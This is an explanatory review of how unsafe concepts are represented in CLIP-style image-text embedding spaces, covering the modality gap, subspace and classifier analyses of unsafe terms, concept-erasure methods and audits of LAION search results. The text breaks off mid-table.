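# Unsafe Concepts in Image-Text Embedding Spaces and Their Reach from Ordinary Words

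## What is a shared image-text embedding space, and what counts as reaching an unsafe concept?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that turn images and text into vectors in one shared space. OpenAI released the first version in January 2021, and the name now also covers the many models that other groups have trained in the same way. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is 512 numbers long in one widely used version. The text encoder turns a word or sentence into an embedding of the same length. If training has gone well, the embedding of a dog photograph is closer to that of "a photo of a dog" than to that of "a photo of a bus", and simple arithmetic is enough to compare pictures with text.

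The training pairs come from the web, which contains pornography, gore and hate propaganda. Safety studies usually define unsafe concepts by a list of categories. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) uses the seven standard in work on image generators: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. A word that directly names one of these subjects is an explicit term. The harder cases are words that name none of these subjects but may still lead to them.

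### How two encoders come to share a space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They used the text that came with each image as its description, rather than labels from annotators.

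Training proceeds in batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768 in the original run. Each encoder processes its half of the batch, a linear projection brings both outputs to the same number of dimensions, and the program scales every vector to length one. It then computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. For two vectors u and v this is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

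or the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one the denominator drops out and the dot product is the answer. A full batch gives a table of N² similarities, a little over a billion, and only the N values on its diagonal belong to pairs that really occurred together. The training loss is low when those values are high and the rest are low. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write it as two losses and average them, which comes to

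$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_j\cdot y_i/\tau)}\right]$$

Here x_i is the embedding of the i-th image, y_i is the embedding of its text, and τ is a number called the temperature. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image i out of all N texts in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for text i out of all N images. Training also adjusts the temperature, which in CLIP ends at 1/100. At that temperature, a candidate whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight, so small differences in cosine have a large effect on the probabilities.

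The formula has no term for meaning or harm. If a word often appears beside explicit pictures on web pages, training pulls its embedding towards those pictures, just as it pulls "dog" towards pictures of dogs. The loss also depends only on differences between similarities. Adding the same amount to every similarity in the batch multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. Training therefore determines which text fits an image best, but not how high the best score is.

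Four uses of such a space matter for safety. In search, a program embeds the query and returns the images with the highest cosine. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, published indexes for this purpose along with a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, and the same work shows how embeddings filter training data. Its authors started from some 50 billion web images and threw out English pairs with a cosine below 0.28 and all others below 0.26, which removed around 90%. That cut-off tests whether a text fits its image, and an explicit image with an accurate caption fits perfectly well. (After the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material, LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, released a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs, as *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts.)

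Content moderation is another use. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged pornographic and otherwise inappropriate images with two classifiers that take CLIP embeddings as input. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a prompt check in which a small extra network reshapes the CLIP text embedding before the system compares it with sets of benign and harmful concepts. The remaining use is conditioning, in which a text encoder's embeddings of the user's prompt steer what a generator such as Stable Diffusion draws. A word with a badly placed embedding can therefore affect several systems at once.

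### The modality gap

Liang and colleagues found that CLIP places image embeddings and text embeddings in two completely separate regions, so a picture and its caption do not end up side by side. For 5,000 captioned photographs, the centres of the two sets of embeddings were 0.82 apart, with the embeddings on a sphere of radius 1. This separation is called the modality gap. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) also shows it in two later models of the family, SigLIP and SigLIP2.

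Its effect on the scores is large. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to grade image captions. They never observed a negative cosine between an image and a text, and generally saw values from roughly 0 to 0.4. LAION's cut-off for including a pair in its dataset is 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees. Liang and colleagues compared captions with one another at the final layer of CLIP's text encoder and found an average cosine of 0.51 over all pairs. On these figures, a caption tends to be closer to an unrelated caption than to the picture it describes.

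Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues traced it partly to the start of training, when two encoders with random weights each map all their inputs into a separate narrow cone. They also traced it partly to the loss, which rose at CLIP's temperature when they moved the image and text embeddings closer together. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that a gap appears even when training starts without one, and that only a few dimensions drive it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including mismatched pairs, too little training and skewed training data.

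*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment. Two encoders started with identical weights and both received images of handwritten digits, which ruled out different starting points and differences between pictures and language as causes of the gap. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings coincided at first and then immediately separated. The models were tiny, but the result makes the gap look more like a by-product of training two separate encoders with a contrastive loss than a reflection of some real difference between what images and texts express.

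The modality gap can make similarity scores misleading when texts and images are ranked together. In an example from *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a picture of Mount Fuji ranks below the sentence "this is a great paper" for the query "Mountain Fuji". The researchers also replaced a growing share of a collection of text documents with screenshots of the same text. Ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.22 with no screenshots to 0.02 with 99% screenshots, because the few remaining texts ranked above the screenshots whether or not they were relevant. It rose to 0.36 with only screenshots, since the bias then affected every candidate equally and no longer distorted the ranking. It is therefore fair to rank images against each other by their similarity to a word, but not to compare a text-to-image score with a text-to-text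 score or use the same threshold for both.

Li and colleagues subtracted the average text embedding from every text embedding and the average image embedding from every image embedding, which improved their mixed searches by up to 26 percentage points. But *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes two earlier attempts to narrow the gap after training that reportedly worsened performance on other tasks, so the gap is not simply a fault to correct.

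CLIP's training loss never compares one text with another or one image with another, and *Cross the Gap* (2025) concludes that CLIP's similarities of this sort are suboptimal for retrieval. Herzog and Wang dispute this for images. On an easy set of cat and dog pictures, CLIP's retrieval precision was 99.3 for text queries and only 87.1 for image queries, but DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, scored even lower on the image queries, at 81.8. They attribute the lower precision on image queries to the task, since two pictures can be alike in many ways besides the animal they show. Their argument covers only images, however, and in Li and colleagues' experiment CLIP did worse at finding texts from a text query (0.22) than at finding screenshots from one (0.36). A list of the words nearest to a given word is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than a ranking of images for that word.

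### Encoding a concept and reaching it

An embedding space encodes a concept if the concept occupies a region that can be separated from the rest of the space. For everyday things such as dogs, *SpaceVLM* (2025) offers a strict criterion, which is that the embeddings form a cluster so compact and well separated that a single cosine threshold decides whether a new embedding belongs to it. A looser criterion requires only a flat boundary that a linear classifier can find. Park and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell unsafe terms from general harmless ones, and it recognised 94.5% of the unsafe terms held back from its training. This is evidence that the space encodes unsafe concepts, but it does not show whether harmless words lead to them. A moderator would want the encoding without those links from harmless words, because a classifier cannot detect violence from embeddings that contain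 no information about it.

A text reaches an unsafe concept indirectly when it contains no explicit term but still leads to unsafe content. Establishing this requires a comparison, because every word has some cosine similarity with every direction in the space. The word "bedroom" may well lie a little nearer to erotic photographs than "glacier" does, but that alone is no cause for concern. The link becomes interesting when an explicit image outranks harmless images that fit the word just as well, or when unsafe results turn up more often than they do for comparable words. Lying close to the unsafe region is not enough either. Park and colleagues found that terms for medical emergencies and combat sports lie closer to the boundary than general harmless terms do, as one would expect from their subjects. Such permitted neighbours of unsafe content are called safety-adjacent.

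Indirect access can arise from association, when the training data often paired an ordinary word with unsafe content. If many captions of erotic photographs contained the word "bedroom", training would move the word's embedding closer to those of the photographs. Indirect access can also arise from visual resemblance. Tomato sauce on a white shirt looks like blood, so a picture of it may be embedded near pictures of wounds even if no caption ever linked the two. Cleaner captions would weaken the association between "bedroom" and erotic photographs, but they would not affect the resemblance between sauce and blood.

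In composition, two or more concepts that are harmless separately become unsafe together. A schoolchild and a glass of wine are each harmless, but a schoolchild drinking the wine is a picture of underage drinking, and an encoder should place this text near other illegal acts. Simple arithmetic on embeddings captures some combinations. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), the vector for a group of dogs, minus the one for a single dog, plus the one for a single bird, correctly picks out groups of birds. But the sum of two harmless vectors lies between them, and the region for the unsafe combination may be elsewhere.

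Experimenters look for indirect access in four ways:

- Nearest words: embed an ordinary word and list the words with the most similar embeddings.
- Image retrieval: rank a collection of images by their similarity to the word and inspect the top of the list.
- Inversion: adjust an image, starting from noise, until its embedding matches the word's, as Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, did, with some unsafe results even for "a beautiful landscape".
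- Generation: give the word to an image generator as a prompt and count the unsafe pictures.

A retrieval test can return only images in its collection, and the results of a generation test depend on the generator's training as well as the encoder's. An explicit picture from any such test is not enough alone to tell whether the words reached an unsafe concept through association, resemblance or composition.

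### An example in two dimensions

An invented two-dimensional space shows how a word can pass a safety check and still lead to an explicit image. In this space, (1, 0) is a harmless direction and (0, 1) is an unsafe one. An ordinary word is at (0.8, 0.6), an explicit image at (0.6, 0.8) and a harmless image at (1, 0). All these vectors have length one, so the cosine between any two is their dot product.

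| The word compared with | Working | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| the unsafe direction | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |
| the explicit image | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| the harmless image | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |

A filter that blocks any text scoring 0.7 or more against the unsafe direction does not block the word, yet a search with the same word ranks the explicit image first. The filter compares the word with the pure unsafe direction, which is 53 degrees away, while the search compares it with an image that is itself a mixture and is only 16 degrees away. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would block the word, but also every other text at that angle, including any medical or sporting terms. Applying the original threshold to images would also work in this case, since the explicit image scores 0.8 against the unsafe direction.

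These cosines are much higher than the ones Hessel and colleagues saw between real images and texts, and the example so far has no modality gap. We can add one with a third coordinate, which is +0.41 for every text and −0.41 for every image, and shrink the other two coordinates so that all vectors keep length one. The gap between texts and images is then 0.82, as in CLIP. The word now scores 0.63 with the explicit image and 0.50 with the harmless one, so both scores are lower but their order is the same. A harmless text with the same first two coordinates as the harmless image would score 0.83, higher than both images. Without the gap, it would have scored 0.80, below the explicit image. The harmless text would therefore come first in a ranking of texts and images together, even though the explicit image would still come first in a ranking of images alone.

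## Are unsafe concepts encoded in the space, and what shape do they take?

Several safeguards for image generators estimate a fixed set of unsafe directions from a list of words and then steer every prompt away from them. This works well only if unsafe terms lie together in a small part of the space that contains few harmless terms. Park and colleagues tested this assumption, in part by training a classifier to recognise unsafe terms.

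The tests use the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, a CLIP model whose embeddings have 768 dimensions. A language model supplied 30 words or short phrases for each of the seven unsafe categories, 210 in all. It also supplied 180 general harmless terms (nature, animals, food and so on) and 150 safety-adjacent ones from combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery. The researchers fixed all the lists before running the tests.

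### A boundary between unsafe and harmless terms

The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each of the 768 numbers in an embedding x by a learned weight, adds up the results, and labels the term unsafe if

$$w \cdot x + b > 0$$

The points where the sum is zero form a flat boundary through the space. The classifier flagged 94.5% of new unsafe terms, 3.4% of general harmless terms and 27.0% of safety-adjacent ones.

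The classifier succeeded on unsafe terms it had not seen in training, which shows that unsafe terms have something in common that the embeddings encode. Perfect separation of the training terms would not show this. The unsafe and general lists together contain 390 terms, fewer than the number of dimensions, and with so few points a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, even groups picked at random.

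It is less clear what the unsafe terms have in common. The general harmless list consists largely of concrete things such as "mountain" and "sandwich", while the unsafe list has many abstract nouns and adjectives, including words for moods such as "hopelessness". A classifier could do fairly well on these lists by detecting unpleasantness or abstractness. The safety-adjacent terms are harder to classify, with a false positive rate about eight times that of the general harmless list. Some of those errors may come from conflicting labels. "Bleeding" is listed as unsafe under self-harm and as safety-adjacent under medical emergencies, but it has only one embedding, so a classifier must get one of the two labels wrong.

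A rate of 3.4% is low, but it would still put 340 of 10,000 everyday words on the unsafe side. Words on the harmless side can also return unsafe search results, as the two-dimensional example above showed. Park and colleagues' geometric tests cannot show whether ordinary words retrieve unsafe images, because they compare texts only with other texts.

### Do the seven categories share a subspace?

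Park and colleagues studied the shape of the unsafe terms by describing each category with an unsafe subspace, spanned by a small set of directions estimated from the category's terms. They made the terms' embeddings the columns of a matrix and applied singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the embeddings' squared length, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. The first k directions form the columns of a matrix U and define a subspace of rank k.

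One angle is enough to compare two lines, but comparing two subspaces of rank k takes k of them, called principal angles. The smallest is the angle between the two directions, one from each subspace, that lie closest together. The next is the smallest angle among directions at right angles to those already chosen, and so on. For subspaces U and V, with σ_j(M) for the j-th singular value of a matrix M, the angles and their average are

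$$\theta_j = \arccos \sigma_j(U^\top V), \qquad \bar\theta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\theta_j$$

The overlap of the two subspaces contains much the same information on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{ov}(U,V) = \frac{1}{k}\|U^\top V\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_j$$

It is 1 if the subspaces coincide, and on average k/768 if both are random.

A subspace is only worth removing if different word lists lead to roughly the same one. The researchers drew two samples of terms from one category, estimated a subspace from each, and repeated this 100 times per category and sample size. The average overlap for unsafe categories was 0.342 with samples of five terms, 0.563 with ten and 0.646 with twenty. For harmless categories it was 0.372, 0.618 and 0.728. An unsafe subspace therefore depends heavily on who wrote the word list, and it is no more stable than a subspace for an ordinary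 topic. (The figures for twenty terms need some caution. According to the paper the two samples had no terms in common, which is impossible with a list of 30, and shared terms would raise the overlap.)

The next comparison was between categories. As a reference for what related categories look like, the researchers used groups of dog breeds.

| Subspaces compared | Average overlap, ranks 4 to 12 |
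|---|---|
| Groups of dog breeds | 0.076 |
| Unsafe categories | 0.028 |
| Unrelated harmless categories | 0.021 |
| Random subspaces, by the formula | about 0.010 |

An overlap of 0.028 corresponds to a typical angle of about 80 degrees, and 0.076 to about 74 degrees. Even the groups of dog breeds are close to perpendicular, so the scale is compressed. On that scale, the unsafe categories resemble unrelated topics much more than related ones.

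This conclusion is limited because Park and colleagues centred each category's embeddings by subtracting their average before comparing categories. Centring keeps the differences among a category's terms but removes whatever they all share, so the test could not detect whether all seven categories lay off to the same side of ordinary vocabulary. The low overlap shows that hateful terms differ from one another in other ways than violent terms do, but it does not show that the two categories have nothing in common.

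### Coverage and effective rank

A safeguard also has to work on unsafe content that its authors did not list. Park and colleagues measured this by coverage, the share of an embedding's squared length that lies inside a subspace:

$$\mathrm{cov}(x;U) = \frac{\|U^\top x\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

Coverage is 1 for an embedding entirely inside the subspace and 0 for one at right angles to it. They left out one category c, estimated a pooled subspace from the other six, and divided the average coverage of the omitted category by that of the six:

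$$\mathrm{HTR}(c) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{terms of } c)}{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{terms of the other six})}$$

A ratio near 1 would mean that the subspace transfers to a new kind of harm. The ratios for the omitted categories stayed far below 1, even with more directions. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the subspace was built to fit the terms in the denominator. New terms from the six known categories would have been a fairer comparison.

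The remaining measure of shape is effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of embeddings occupies. If σ_j is the j-th singular value of the matrix of embeddings, σ_j² is the amount of squared length along direction j, and

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{\ell}\sigma_\ell^2}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big)$$

The effective rank is 1 if one direction holds everything and m if m directions hold equal shares. It was around 22 for individual unsafe categories and 187.47 for all seven together. Removing 187 directions from every prompt as a safeguard would delete about a quarter of the 768 dimensions.

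These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Once centred, 30 terms can occupy at most 29 dimensions and 210 terms at most 209, so both values are close to their ceilings and depend on the length of the lists. The paper also gives no effective rank for its harmless lists, so readers cannot tell whether unsafe terms are any more scattered than, say, foods. The two values are also inconsistent. By the formula, seven categories of effective rank 22 can reach at most about 160 when pooled (7 × 22 for the variation inside them, plus 6 for the differences between their averages), so one of the figures must come from a calculation other than the published one. The general point that a handful of directions cannot hold all the unsafe terms still holds, but the exact number deserves little weight.

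### What happens when the unsafe directions are removed?

Projection removes a subspace by subtracting the part of each embedding that lies inside it and scaling the rest back to length one:

$$x' = \frac{(I - UU^\top)\,x}{\|(I - UU^\top)\,x\|}$$

Park and colleagues then compared each term before and after. They took the cosine similarity of x and x′, and they also checked how many of the term's ten nearest vocabulary words were still among its nearest ten, with more weight for closer neighbours. If N(x) is the set of those ten neighbours, the score is

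$$\mathrm{WNP@10} = \frac{\sum_{v\in N(x)\cap N(x')}\cos(x,v)}{\sum_{v\in N(x)}\cos(x,v)}$$

The score is 1 if all ten neighbours survive projection and 0 if none do. Projection disturbed the unsafe terms most, as intended, followed by safety-adjacent terms and then general harmless terms. Removing more directions did more damage to the safety-adjacent terms and began to damage the general ones too. Removing a small unsafe subspace therefore leaves much of the unsafe content in place, while removing a large one also removes harmless meanings. The researchers' own safeguard, CALM, addresses this by correcting each prompt only for the categories it seems to involve. *InGuard* (2026) is similarly selective: it stores 34 concepts, but removes only the directions of the 11 gore concepts from a prompt flagged only for gore.

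Park and colleagues repeated the tests on two more text encoders, the larger OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 and T5. After projection, unsafe terms again changed most in both, though the amount of change differed between them. T5 is more informative because it learned from text alone. If its embeddings also place safety-adjacent words near unsafe ones, training on image-text pairs cannot be the only cause. Medical and violent words occur in similar sentences, which may be enough to place them close together. However, the reported agreement is qualitative and concerns the effects of projection, without detection rates or effective ranks for the other encoders.

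### How terms can be separable and still scattered

One flat boundary can separate unsafe terms from harmless ones even when the unsafe terms share little. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the seven unsafe categories has its own axis and that harmless topics have other axes. Every unsafe term has the coordinate 1 on its category's axis and 0 elsewhere. Terms from different categories are then at right angles, and no compact region holds them all. Yet the sum of the seven unsafe coordinates is 1 for every unsafe term and 0 for every harmless one, so a classifier that uses this sum makes no mistakes. If it were trained on only six of the categories, it would miss the seventh completely.

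The unsafe terms could also all tilt slightly towards one extra axis, so that each has a coordinate of 0.96 on its own axis and 0.28 on the shared one. Terms from different categories would still have a cosine of only 0.28², or about 0.08, which is an angle of more than 85 degrees. A classifier that uses only the shared coordinate would detect all seven categories, including any that were missing from its training. But deleting the shared axis would still leave 92% of each unsafe term's squared length. And a subspace that contains all the terms of six categories would capture less than 3% of the squared length of a term from the seventh.

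Both versions are compatible with high accuracy on new terms and low overlap between categories. Park and colleagues withheld terms from the classifier, but they could have told the two versions apart by withholding a whole category. The difference matters to moderators because a classifier would recognise an unlisted kind of harm only in the tilted version.

A tilted term has a cosine of just 0.28 with the shared unsafe direction, so a similarity filter could miss it, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. *PurifyGen* (2025) raises the related problem that an embedding may lie near both safe and unsafe directions, or near neither. Its safeguard therefore measures how far each token of a prompt is from a set of toxic concepts and a set of clean ones, and treats the token as risky if the toxic set is at least as close as the clean one.

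### Prototypes learned from pictures

All the evidence so far comes from word lists, but Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) used images in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. For each of the seven unsafe categories, they wrote 400 prompts and paired each with a version that kept the scene but left out the unsafe concept. They generated four images from each version with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and embedded them with CLIP's image encoder. For each scene, they then subtracted every harmless embedding from every unsafe one, which gave 6,400 differences per category.

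Each difference points from a harmless version of a scene towards an unsafe one. If "violence" were a single direction, the differences would be roughly parallel. Cai and colleagues grouped the differences with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, and called the centre of each cluster a prototype. They used 16 prototypes for each unsafe category, compared with two for a cartoon character and one for a painter's style.

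To find out what a prototype stood for, they first trained a text counterpart of it. This was a string of freely adjustable vectors in place of words, which they tuned for 2,000 steps until its embedding pointed as nearly as possible in the prototype's direction. Then they ranked every token in CLIP's vocabulary by its similarity to the result. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that the encoder reads.)

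The prototypes within each category had different kinds of nearest tokens. For sexual content, four of the 16 prototypes were closest to words for nudity and three to words for underwear and swimwear, while others matched male bodies or styles of art photography. For illegal activity, five matched graffiti and street art, four matched locks, doors and confinement, and the rest included drugs, gambling and masked people. This supports Park and colleagues' description of the categories as scattered, and suggests that even a single category contains several different concepts.

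K-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests, so getting 16 prototypes doesn't prove that there are 16 meanings. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Cai and colleagues used the prototypes to steer the image generator away from sexual content. A nudity detector flagged fewer images as they increased the number of prototypes from 1 to 16, and going beyond 16 helped little. Shocking content followed a similar pattern. One average direction evidently misses much of what these categories contain. However, the stronger steering with 16 prototypes also made the images match their prompts less well.

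Many of the tokens nearest to unsafe concepts are everyday words. Words for doors and fences appear under illegal activity, laughter and office work under harassment, corridors and lifts under self-harm, and bars and their staff under violence. These words do not necessarily lead to unsafe pictures, because the word nearest to a concept may have many closer neighbours of its own. A picture of a burglary usually contains a door, so "door" may well be among the words closest to a burglary prototype. But a search for "door" ranks images, and many pictures of ordinary doors may fit the word better.

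The similarities are also low, and none of the listed tokens has a cosine above 0.23 with its prototype. One of the sexual prototypes had a cosine of only 0.07 with its closest token, which the researchers attributed to noise. For another, the closest token was a personal name, which they labelled as dataset bias.

Cai and colleagues attribute the prominence of graffiti to training captions that often associate it with vandalism and crime. That would be association in the sense used here, but their method cannot confirm it, because the differences come from prompts the researchers created and images Stable Diffusion generated. If the prompts for illegal activity often included vandalism, graffiti would appear among the prototypes regardless of how captions on the web describe it.

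### Concept directions in CLIP's weights

A third approach needs neither unsafe prompts nor unsafe pictures to find candidate directions. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, looked for concepts in the weights of the image encoder itself, using an OpenCLIP model trained on two billion image-text pairs from LAION. They examined its attention heads, the components that move information from one part of an image to another. For each head, they combined the weights that determine what information it moves into a single matrix and factorised it:

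$$W_{VO} = U\Sigma V^\top$$

Each column of U is a direction the head reads from its input, the matching column of V is the direction it writes to its output, and the singular value in Σ is the strength of the connection. Each head has 64 such pairs of directions, and the last four layers have 16 heads each, for a total of 4,096 pairs.

To name a direction, Gentile and colleagues projected it into the shared space and approximated it by a weighted sum of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a database of over a million concepts. The program chooses the phrases one at a time. If r is the part of the direction still unexplained and S is the set of phrases already chosen, the next phrase is the one whose embedding γ has the highest value of

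$$r\cdot\gamma + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{\gamma'\in S}\gamma\cdot\gamma'$$

The first term rewards a phrase for explaining the part of a direction that earlier phrases leave unexplained, and the second rewards it for resembling those earlier phrases. Many directions received clear labels, such as a colour, a material or a type of place. But the second term favours tidy labels by design, and even 50 phrases did not fully reproduce every direction.

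A program can label a direction as violent only if its dictionary contains violent words. Two word lists used in earlier interpretability studies had no sexual or violent terms. With ConceptNet, which keeps such terms, the researchers found directions for nudity and violence.

The researchers then tried to remove the unsafe concepts. A language model rated each direction's phrases for unsafe content from 1 to 5. The researchers set the direction's singular value to zero if the rating was 4 or 5, and to −1 if it was 3, which reverses the direction's effect. They tested the edited model on a collection in which every unsafe image and caption has a safe counterpart. A successful edit should return the safe counterpart of an unsafe query, so they measured the percentage of queries for which it appeared in the top ten results.

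| Query | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text | 29.3 | 29.5 |
| Unsafe image | 38.9 | 40.4 |
| Safe text | 75.1 | 74.5 |
| Safe image | 77.0 | 77.3 |

Gentile and colleagues present this as an improvement, but for unsafe text it amounts to 0.2 percentage points. When they used the same kind of edit to remove directions for backgrounds, the model's accuracy on the hardest group of a bird-recognition test rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. So the method can change what the encoder responds to, and its failure on unsafe text needs another explanation. Unsafe content may be spread over more directions than the language model flagged, or it may pass through earlier layers and other components that the edit did not touch. Both explanations would fit the scattered geometry that Park and colleagues found in text, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

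The edit also left the text encoder unchanged, so every word kept its embedding. Any pull from an ordinary word towards unsafe images could weaken only if the image embeddings changed.

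## Which ordinary words lie close to sexual or hateful content?

Cai and colleagues' lists show which tokens lie nearest to an unsafe concept. Finding the images nearest to an ordinary word instead requires searching a large image collection. LAION provided an early way to do this in 2021, when it released LAION-400M, a dataset of 414 million image-text pairs that preceded LAION-5B, with a public search page that ran on CLIP. Users soon complained that harmless queries returned pornography and violence.

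For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tested the search page on 12 September 2021 by entering adjectives of size, nationalities, and everyday words for aunts, mothers and grandmothers in several languages. The page returned images from pornographic websites, some of them showing sexual violence. They report that even words with a weak link to women or femininity returned such images.

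The audit gives examples but does not report what share of the results was explicit for any query, or compare that share systematically with results for similar words about men. The results also depend on both the encoder and the index. If a third of the indexed pictures that fit a word are explicit, an encoder with no preference between explicit and harmless pictures would still return about a third explicit results. If nine tenths of the results from the same index were explicit, the encoder would have to be ranking explicit pictures higher. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the explicit share in both the index and the results.

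### What the captions contain

Birhane and colleagues raised this objection themselves and tried to answer it without the search engine. They collected all captions containing "desi" (a term for South Asian people and culture), "nun" or "Latina", three words from their searches. They checked whether each caption or its image's web address also contained any of seven strings, most of them sexual.

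| Word | Captions with the word | Also matching the list | Share | Matches that LAION's own label marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 | 34.1% | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 | 16.4% | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 | 28.2% | 918 |

LAION estimated that under 1% of the whole dataset was unsafe, so these shares look very high. If they are roughly right, these words often appear with sexual content in the training captions.

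But the list overcounts. It includes "hot" and "adult", so a shop's listing for an adult-size nun costume is a match. The paper describes a simple string match and doesn't say whether the strings had to be whole words. If they didn't, "hot" also matches "photo", which is common in web addresses, and "sex" matches "unisex". The audit also found many harmless images with sexual tags in their captions, which count as matches. The list also misses explicit pictures with neutral captions and addresses. Without a count for an unrelated word such as "teacher", we can't tell how many matches an ordinary word would get by chance.

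The last column of the table gives another reason for caution. LAION had used CLIP to label each image as unsafe, unsure or unlikely to be unsafe. Of the 11,782 matches for "desi", CLIP labeled only 164 as unsafe, 2,291 as unsure and 9,327 as unlikely. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the label is unreliable. That is plausible, since LAION said the label favored false alarms over misses, but the label and the word list would also disagree if the word list caught many harmless images. Counting only the matches that were also labeled unsafe would cut the share for "desi" from 34.1% to 0.5%. Someone would have to check a sample of the images to find out which measure is more accurate.

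The encoder also affects what the index contains. LAION-400M includes only pairs with a CLIP cosine similarity of at least 0.3. Birhane and colleagues tested two captions for an astronaut's portrait. An accurate caption scored 0.28 and one that called her a smiling housewife scored 0.31, so the filter would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. The example shows how an encoder's associations can affect which pairs enter a dataset, and therefore which pairs later encoders learn from. Because it was chosen to make a point, it doesn't show how often this happens.

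The audit shows that ordinary words led to explicit images in one index in 2021. It also suggests that association is the most likely reason, but it doesn't measure how strong the associations are.

### The embedding association test

Most later studies measure associations with an embedding association test. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in 2017 for word embeddings, as a counterpart to a psychological test that times how quickly people pair two concepts. The test takes two sets of items, X and Y, such as pictures of women and pictures of men. It compares them by their similarity to two sets of attributes, A and B, such as sexual phrases and job titles. The score of a single item w is

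$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the effect size is the difference between the two sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the sets are the same size, d cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if all items within each set have the same score.

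An invented example with four pictures shows how the test works:

| Picture | Mean cosine with sexual phrases | Mean cosine with job titles | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Woman 2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Man 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Man 2 | 0.19 | 0.21 | −0.02 |

The women's average score is 0.02 and the men's is 0. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.019, so d is 0.02/0.019, or about 1.07. This is a large effect, even though one of the men scores higher than one of the women.

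Only half of the difference comes from the sexual phrases. On average, the women's pictures are 0.01 closer to those phrases than the men's are, and the men's are 0.01 closer to the job titles than the women's are. A positive d could come from the job titles alone. It can also be positive even when the women's pictures are closer to job titles than to sexual phrases. If every cosine in the first column were 0.05 lower, all four pictures would be closer to the job titles, but d would still be 1.07.

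The effect size, d, also doesn't show how large the differences in cosine similarity are, because dividing all the scores by ten would leave it unchanged. At CLIP's temperature, a difference of 0.02 changes the odds between two captions by a factor of e², or about 7, while a difference of 0.002 changes them by only about 20%.

### Sexual phrases and pictures of professional women

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, ran this test on eight of OpenAI's CLIP models and one OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. For each of three fields, they collected 20 pictures of women and 20 of men from Google Images, excluding famous people and anything sexually suggestive. The texts were six phrases that describe a person as a sexual or romantic partner and six job titles from the field, each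 in five sentence templates. A positive d means that the women's pictures are more similar to the sexual phrases, relative to the job titles, than the men's are.

| Field | Lowest d | Highest d | Average of nine models | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
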